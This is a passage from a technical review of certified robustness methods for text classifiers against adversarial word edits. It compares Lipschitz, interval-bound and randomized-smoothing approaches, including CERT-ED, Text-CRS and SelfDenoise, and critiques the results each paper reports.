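Curvature would help if the linear term used the actual slope at the original text. If z = 1 there, the slope of tanh is 0.42, and the bound is 0.42 × 0.26 + 0.026 ≈ 0.135, close to the true worst case of 0.132. The proof in *S-GBT* starts from the slope at the original text but then replaces it with the global limit G, which loses this advantage. Keeping the local slope would require care with max-pooling, because the slope jumps when a different window becomes the highest.

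The penalty has no effect where the curvature is zero, as in S4's linear steps. ReLU networks also have zero curvature almost everywhere, so the new CNN uses tanh.

### The claim of a 23.4% improvement

Both papers tested CNNs and BiLSTMs on IMDB film reviews and on Yahoo! Answers, where the model sorts questions and answers into ten topics. They ran three attacks on 1,000 test texts. A genetic search chose substitute words from counter-fitted word vectors, PWWS chose them from the lexical database WordNet, and PSO chose them from another lexical database, HowNet.

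With GBM, the CNN had a natural accuracy of 90.2% on IMDB, compared with 81.7% for interval training. Its accuracy under attack was 76.3% for PWWS and 76.6% for the genetic search, each less than a point above interval training. The lead was much larger under PSO, at 84.3% to 75.9%. The BiLSTM also scored 84.3% under PSO, 16.7 points above interval training, and Bouri and Saoud call this figure "certified robust accuracy" in their introduction.

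*S-GBT* uses the same term for its main result, which is again accuracy under PSO. A CNN on Yahoo reaches 90.7%, 23.4 points above GBM. Neither paper reports the share of texts that its inequality certifies, so neither figure is a certified robust accuracy.

Another problem with the comparison with GBM is that Bouri and colleagues ran their attacks on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. The CNN's natural accuracy on Yahoo was 63.3%, so 90.7% of its correct answers is about 57.4% of all texts.

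The GBM scores in *S-GBT* are identical to those in the original paper, which describes its 1,000 texts as a random sample and mentions no such filter. The scores for interval training also suggest that no filter was used. The CNN trained with that method has 76.0% accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues found when they counted all reviews.

The table shows accuracy under PSO. The last column converts the *S-GBT* scores to a share of all texts by multiplying them by natural accuracy.

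| Data and model | GBM: natural | GBM: under PSO | S-GBT: natural | S-GBT: under PSO, correct texts only | S-GBT: under PSO, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this basis, the reported gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo becomes a loss of about 10. GBM also leads in the other eleven comparisons, including those under PWWS and the genetic attack. Its lead is 0.7 to 2.6 points for the BiLSTM on IMDB, which could be chance, and 8.6 to 12.5 points elsewhere.

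If the original GBM scores left out misclassified texts, S-GBT would be ahead of GBM for both models on Yahoo and for the BiLSTM on IMDB, but still behind for the CNN on IMDB. For the CNN on Yahoo, S-GBT would score 57.4% and GBM 49.0%, measured over all texts. The description of the sample and the match with Jia's result make it unlikely that misclassified texts were left out. Rerunning both methods on the same texts would settle the question.

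Bouri and Saoud also tried GBM with BERT as a frozen embedding layer below a smaller network. Accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews was 90.6% under the TextFooler attack, compared with 84.4% for the best rival. But G starts from BERT's output vectors and doesn't limit how far a substitution can move them, so it cannot certify the whole model against word changes.

### A penalty on the word vectors

In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, the penalty acts on the embedding module. It measures the size of the box that interval training draws around a word and its substitutes. If φ(w) is the vector of word w, the size is

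B(w) = Σⱼ max |φ(w)ⱼ − φ(w′)ⱼ|, with the maximum over all w′ in S(w).

If two substitutes differ from the original by (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), B is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Minimising B alone could pull the whole vocabulary together, since chains of synonyms link words with very different meanings. The loss therefore also pushes w away from randomly chosen words v until they are a distance α apart:

L_emb = B(w) + α − average of min(‖φ(w) − φ(v)‖₁, α).

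The norm sums the differences across all coordinates, and α is 10. This idea comes from *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which pulled synonyms together and pushed other words apart.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed network, the width of the final score intervals is at most a constant times the size of the widest embedding box. The constant comes from multiplying the absolute weights of the later layers, so smaller boxes help only if later training doesn't make those weights much larger. Their experiments showed this problem when they trained the rest of the network after 20 passes of training on the word vectors. One pass of ordinary training gave useful certificates, but more passes reduced certified accuracy.

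The table gives certified accuracy for a CNN. The certificates come from interval bounds and need no sampling. Each score is the median of five runs.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| Embedding penalty, then one ordinary pass | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| Embedding penalty with interval training | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

Combining the two methods raises certified accuracy by 4.9 to 8.1 points over interval training alone. Interval training already includes the word vectors' boxes in its worst-case loss, and Wang and colleagues kept Jia's trainable layer before the CNN. The further gain from penalising the boxes directly is therefore good evidence that regularising one module separately can help.

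On IMDB, the small CNN also beats CISS with BERT. Wang and colleagues give 75.25% for CISS, which is the score from Zhao's quicker tests with 300 noise samples. But some of the CNN's lead comes from Wang and colleagues keeping many words that have no substitutes, which Jia and colleagues had deleted. Keeping these words makes certificates easier to obtain. With Jia's rule, the CNN's score falls to 82.40%, and interval training alone reaches 76.16%. Wang and colleagues say they use Jia's substitution sets, but they also describe a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, which could shorten the lists.

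Certified accuracy on IMDB also depended on the norm used in the penalty. It fell to 60.60% when the penalty measured only the widest coordinate of each box, because the other coordinates could remain wide.

Wang and colleagues also trained with only part of each substitution set and certified against the whole set. As they removed more words, certified accuracy fell rapidly with interval training but stayed fairly stable with ordinary training plus the embedding penalty. The penalty could therefore make certificates depend less on exactly which substitutions are listed in training. It could also be applied to BERT's word vectors, but the interval bounds that turn smaller boxes into certificates are too loose for BERT's attention layers.

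### Constraining every layer

A bound on the whole network requires a distance between texts. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant compares numerical vectors, so it doesn't apply directly to text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, a method that uses the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, turning "cat" into "chart" takes two insertions.

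LipsLev applies to CNNs that read characters, and it covers all three modules. For texts P and Q, the margin M between the true class y and another class c satisfies

|M(P) − M(Q)| ≤ ‖w_y − w_c‖ × K₁ × … × K_l × E × d(P, Q).

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, and E limits how far one edit can move the sequence of character vectors. E is the larger of two values: the greatest length of any vector, which covers insertions and deletions, and the greatest distance between two vectors, which covers replacements. Each K is the constant of one convolutional layer, found by adding the norms of its weights at each position in the window. The first factor measures the difference between the head's weights for the two classes. If the product of all the factors before d is 1 and the smallest margin is 2.5, the prediction is certified against any two edits.

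Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried two ways to keep the product small. One adds the product to the loss as a penalty with weight λ. The other divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, so the product is at most 1. The table gives results on validation texts from SST-2, using Euclidean norms.

| Training | Product of constants | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
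| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 37.7 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Division by the constants | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |

The model with the highest certified accuracy, 34.1%, has a natural accuracy barely above 55.7%, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer would score on both measures. With weaker penalties, the model remains accurate but has almost no certificates. Reducing the product fifteenfold, from 129.1 to 8.8, raised certified accuracy to only 0.1%. This is a reason for caution about GBM, whose penalty reduced the sum of the CNN's entries by a factor of 2.6. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, but a smaller bound may still be too large to certify anything.

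Dividing by the constants gave better results on AG News. Natural accuracy was 74.80%, and LipsLev certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Testing every one-edit version of each text, up to 85,686 per text, showed that the model was robust on 62.07%. The bound therefore underestimated robustness to one edit by about 23 percentage points, even though the network had only one convolutional layer.

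LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It certified an AG News text in about 0.01 seconds, while testing every edited version took 29 seconds. Interval bounds were even slower, because they required running part of the network on every edited version, but they were sometimes much tighter. On one set of IMDB models, they certified 61.50% of texts against one edit, compared with 31.37% for LipsLev.

Adding convolutional layers reduced both natural and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect that gradients shrink as they pass through the constrained layers, which makes deeper networks hard to train.

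Transformers present a more basic obstacle because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so there is no constant to divide its output by. Image researchers have changed the attention layers or used constants that hold only near a given input, but either approach is difficult to extend to the Levenshtein distance. The tokenizer would also need its own bound, since a single typing error can split one token into several.

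## Unifying over kinds of edit and over larger models

UniT unifies training in one pipeline, but it does not provide one certificate for many kinds of edit or one procedure for evaluating different methods. Its certificates cover only word substitutions, and Ye and colleagues kept different test conditions for its two types of training. Other researchers have worked on certificates for insertions, deletions and reordering, on a common method of evaluation, and on models much larger than BERT.

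### Four edits in two spaces

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes every edit as a change to the word vectors, their order, or both. The method pads each text to a fixed number of slots. One matrix holds the vectors and another records which slot each vector occupies. A synonym swap changes a vector, and reordering changes only which slots the vectors occupy. To delete a word, the method replaces its vector with zeros and moves the empty slot to the end. To insert a word, it overwrites the last slot with the new vector and moves that vector into place.

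Each kind of edit has its own noise and its own radius.

| Edit | Noise | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | random synonyms, closer ones being more likely | the substitutes' ranks in the synonym lists, added up over the text |
| Reordering | shuffling within groups of words | the total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | a complete shuffle, plus Gaussian noise on the vectors | total movement, and the distance between vectors |
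| Deletion | a complete shuffle, with some vectors set to zero at random | total movement, and the number of deleted words |

For substitution, replacing a word with its closest synonym counts as 1 and replacing it with its tenth-closest counts as 10. With two classes and a confident vote, the radius is

R = −(1/ε) ln(1 − p_A + p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, and a smaller ε means stronger noise. If ε = 0.1 and the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, R is about 23. An attacker could then replace 23 words with their closest synonyms, or one word with its 23rd-closest, without changing the prediction.

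Zhang and colleagues freeze the word vectors and train the rest of the network on noisy texts, with a separate model for each kind of edit. Strong Gaussian noise can make this training fail. On IMDB with σ = 1.5, BERT reached 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Starting from a model already trained with weak noise raised accuracy to 84%. Jia and colleagues had similarly found that interval training works better when the boxes grow gradually.

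The table gives the best certified accuracy for BERT over three noise levels. Each score comes from 500 texts, with 100,000 noisy copies per text and 99.9% confidence.

| Data | Ordinary model's accuracy | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

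These scores seem to show almost no loss of accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues give no radius for them. Their graphs show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows, so the table probably counts every correct prediction with a radius above zero, even though its certificate may cover very little.

The comparison with SAFER illustrates the problem. On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues list 86.4% for SAFER and 89.6% for Text-CRS against substitution. SAFER's certificate allows an attacker to replace every word, but Text-CRS reached its score at its lowest noise level, where ε = 0.1 and even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 89 words. The reviews average 215 words, and at this noise level any review with more than 89 replaceable words cannot have a Text-CRS certificate against replacing them all.

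### Whether Text-CRS covers a single insertion or deletion

In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues argue that the insertion and deletion certificates cannot guarantee the prediction against even one arbitrary insertion or deletion. Suppose a five-word text fills all five slots and an attacker deletes the first word. The empty slot moves four places to the end and the other four words move one place each, for a total of 8. The formula for the reordering radius never gives more than n, here 5, which is too small to cover this deletion. For a 200-word text, the total is 398 and the maximum radius is 200.

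This follows from the formula, but the noise may protect the model better than the formula implies. A complete random shuffle makes every order of the same words equally likely. The smoothed model therefore gives the same answer for any order of those words, and the limit on movement is unnecessary. The deletion certificate would then depend only on how many words the attacker removes. Shorter texts with many empty slots also need less movement than the worst case.

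Another obstacle for insertion, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that the Gaussian radii in *Text-CRS* are smaller than the greatest distance between two word vectors. The certificate covers an inserted word only if its vector is close to the one it overwrites, so an attacker who can insert any word can choose one that isn't covered.

Complete shuffling also discards word order, so the smoothed model must give the same label to "not bad, just good" and "not good, just bad", which contain the same words. This hardly matters on IMDB, where BERT had a certified accuracy of 91.8% with the strongest shuffling, about the same as the ordinary model's accuracy. Accuracy would probably fall much more on a task that depends on word order.

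Zhang and colleagues recommend the insertion model as a defence against all four kinds of edit because its noise affects both vectors and word order. They tested it on texts that five attacks had altered to fool ordinary models rather than the smoothed ones. Its certified accuracy, averaged over datasets and networks, ranged from 69.9% against word deletion to 86.2% against reordering. But each certificate is centred on the altered text, so it guarantees only that further small changes would not alter the prediction. It does not show that the original text's certificate covered the attack. Given this and the choice of target models, the scores are closer to a test of accuracy on attacked texts.

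### One certificate for any mix of edits

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach. It deletes each element of a sequence with probability p and takes a vote over the shortened copies. Random deletion alone gives a certificate against any combination of deletions, insertions and replacements. The certificate is a number r, and it covers every text the attacker can reach with at most r edits.

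If an attacker replaces one word and p is 0.9, nine copies in ten lose the word at that position. Those copies are the same for the original and the altered text. With r replaced words, the matching share is pʳ. At worst, all the other copies switch from the true class to the runner-up. The prediction therefore has a certificate if

μ_A − μ_B > 2(1 − pʳ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the vote shares of the top two classes. This is SAFER's condition with pʳ in place of the product of overlaps. Solving for r gives

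r = ⌊ log_p( 1 − (μ_A − μ_B)/2 ) ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the vote shares are 0.95 and 0.05, the logarithm of 0.55 to base 0.9 is 5.67, so r is 5. Five edits require a gap of 0.82 and six require 0.94, while the actual gap is 0.90.

Insertions and deletions change the length of the text, so words can't be matched by position. Huang and colleagues match the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Copies made only from these words match one to one, although their probabilities differ by a fixed factor because one text has more words to delete. In the example, the true class's share could fall from 95% to 85% if a word is replaced, to 85.5% if one is inserted, and to 94.4% if one is deleted. Replacement can reduce the share most, so a certificate for r replacements also covers any other mix of r edits.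 The bound isn't the best possible, because the method that gives the exact Gaussian radius was intractable here.

The first application was malware detection, where attackers add or remove bytes in a file. The smoothed detector had a certified accuracy of 91% against any 128 single-byte edits. It needed on the order of a thousand model runs per file, while checking every altered file would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

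In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes and applied it to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The table shows results at 95% confidence with 4,000 copies per text. The last column gives the most edits that a unanimous vote could certify. This limit follows from the formula because the gap in the vote cannot exceed 1, so pʳ must be more than ½.

| Data | Average length | Words deleted | Natural accuracy | Median certified edits | Most possible |
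|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 80% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| AG News | 38 words | 95% | 87.8% | 3 | 13 |
| IMDB | 231 words | 80% | 89.6% | 1 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 words | 95% | 85.6% | 3 | 13 |
| IMDB | 231 words | 99% | 68.0% | 6 | 68 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 80% | 98.9% | 3 | 3 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 95% | 96.1% | 10 | 13 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 99% | 86.9% | 19 | 68 |

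At 80% deletion, at least half the LUN articles reach the ceiling of three edits, so only a higher deletion rate could give them larger certificates. At 95% deletion, IMDB reviews remain well below the ceiling. As with RanMASK, a review's sentiment can depend on a few words that the noise usually removes.

Deletion also makes the copies faster to process. With 90% of words removed, certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds on an A100, compared with 13.3 seconds for RanMASK, which keeps the text at full length.

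The deletion rate in *AdaptDel* depends on text length, so Huang and colleagues needed new bounds for cases where the original and altered texts have different rates. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly 10⁶ to 10⁷, so a gain of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only four or five more edits.

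CERT-ED comes closest to guaranteeing one model against all kinds of edit at once. Its certificate covers any mixture of word edits, but only a few in total, and moving one word counts as two. SAFER's certificate covers any number of synonym swaps but no inserted words. Neither covers an attack that replaces most words with synonyms and also adds a word. ARC can certify some such mixtures, but only for LSTMs.

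The limit on the number of edits matters in practice. With 90% deletion on IMDB, CERT-ED's median certificate covers two edits. TextFooler, which can replace many words, reduced accuracy at that setting from 87.9% to 54.0%.

Unlike UniT, these methods train on noisy texts without separate penalties for the feature extractor and the classifier head. UniT's distance term could in principle compare a text with a shortened copy. But a copy missing 90% of its words may no longer contain the evidence for its label, and pulling the two texts' vectors together might then do harm.

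### A common procedure for evaluation

Huang and colleagues compare certificates of such different shapes by counting the texts that each one covers. On satirical news, CERT-ED certified a set of texts up to 10¹⁰ times larger than RanMASK's at the same accuracy.

The number of texts a certificate covers is a poor measure of its usefulness. Three arbitrary edits to an IMDB review give at least 10²¹ texts, while the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues give a median of 10³¹. By this measure the synonym certificate is larger, but it covers no texts with inserted words. Most of the 10²¹ texts contain arbitrary words that no attacker would choose if the result had to read naturally.

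Casadio and colleagues propose a general procedure with separate choices for how to alter sentences, what region to draw around their vectors, how to train the network and which algorithm to use for the proof. They ask researchers to report three measures:

- Verifiability is the share of regions in which the proof succeeds.
- Generalisability measures how well the verified regions capture new rewordings of the sentences.
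- Embedding error measures how often a region contains sentences that should have a different label.

Verifiability alone can mislead because of the embedding gap. Proofs succeed most easily for balls that contain hardly any real sentences. Casadio and colleagues did better than balls by drawing a box around the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings, then rotating the box to fit them more closely. They compared boxes and balls by volume and found that the improvement came partly from a better size and partly from the more precise shape.

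They also trained networks on the worst points inside these boxes. These networks were generally easier to verify than those trained by adding altered sentences to the data or by attacking within balls. Stronger rewordings in training helped more, without reducing generalisability. To reduce embedding errors, they recommend checking the rewordings with human judges, cosine similarity and ROUGE-N, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share.

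Proofs that start from a sentence's vector cover a reworded sentence only if its vector falls inside a verified region. Word-substitution methods avoid this problem for texts in their allowed sets, but those sets can include swaps that reverse the meaning, which is comparable to an embedding error.

Papers on word-level attacks could report such errors too. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to check whether successful attacks had kept the meaning of the original text, and it judged that 73% had. For the rest, the classifier's new prediction may sometimes have been right. ChatGPT is an imperfect judge, but this check gives more information than certified accuracy alone.

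The procedure would make results easier to interpret but not directly comparable, because researchers could follow it and still choose different rewordings, texts and confidence levels. A text equivalent of *CTBENCH* would also have to fix these choices and tune each method equally.

### Denoising instead of training

Large language models pose a different problem. Smoothing needs a base model that can classify noisy texts, but fine-tuning a large model on such texts takes a lot of compute, and users of a commercial model often have no access to its weights.

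Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, get around this by asking the model to repair the noise itself. Their method, SelfDenoise, works in four steps:

1. It masks a random share of the words, as RanMASK does.
2. The language model fills in the blanks. If too few words remain, the method simply removes the masks.
3. The same model classifies the repaired text.
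4. A vote over many copies gives the prediction.

Filling in the masked words doesn't weaken the proof. The model receives only the masked text, so the filling and classification steps together count as one base model. The certificate covers replacing a limited share of the words with any others. It uses RanMASK's formula, including the approximation that makes RanMASK's certificates unreliable against well-chosen words.

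Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, an early open language model, without fine-tuning. When an attacker could change 5% of the words, or one word in a 20-word sentence, certified accuracy exceeded RanMASK's by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These are probably relative increases, because the paper also describes a rise from 57% to 64.5% as 13.2%.

Denoising raised Alpaca's accuracy under the TextBugger attack from 45.0% to 55.5% on SST-2 and from 50.5% to 66.0% on AG News, and hardly changed its natural accuracy. These results were still well below those of BERT trained with UniT's penalties, which kept 89.8% and 87.6% under the same attack on the same tasks. The test conditions differed, but Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to 10% of the words, which should have made their test easier.

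It is also slow, because filling the blanks adds a text-generation step to every copy before classification. A later version, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), has the same limitation.

*CluCERT* tries to reduce this computation. A language model first discards all but the most important words. The method then masks some of the remaining words and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources, instead of using the language model for the repair. It groups the resulting copies by meaning and takes a vote within the largest group. The tests used ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the paper appeared in December 2025.

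The table gives the average number of word changes that the paper counts as certified. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT prepared its copies about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, but 1,000 copies for each of 2,000 texts is still two million copies per dataset before the filter removes some.

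There are several reasons to doubt that these numbers are certificates in the strict sense. One is that the proof assumes that hiding every changed word makes the copies of the original and altered texts identical. This is true if the repair uses only the visible words, but CluCERT appears to choose synonyms of the hidden words. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude", the repair may insert "considerate" in the copy of the original text and "impolite" in the copy of the altered one, so the copies still differ.

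The grouping step causes another problem. The bound limits how much an attack can change the vote over all copies, but CluCERT applies it to the vote over only the copies the filter keeps. An attack could also change which copies the filter keeps. The paper proves that grouping enlarges the radius if it increases the winner's lead, but not that the original bound still holds after filtering.

The first step limits what the guarantee covers. CluCERT calculates the radius for the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and may change which words the language model keeps. The formula also relies on much the same approximation as RanMASK's.

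A certificate against arbitrary replacements is even less suitable for mathematics than for sentiment. If a problem asks for the total cost of five tickets, replacing "five" with "six" should change the answer, so a valid certificate would guarantee a wrong answer to the altered problem.

A stronger language model would probably classify masked texts better, which would enlarge SelfDenoise's certificates without changing the method. But no model can reliably recover a word that determines the answer if the visible text gives no clue to it. Training cannot overcome this limit either, which is one reason certificates for short reviews remain small whether the base model is RoBERTa or a much larger one.
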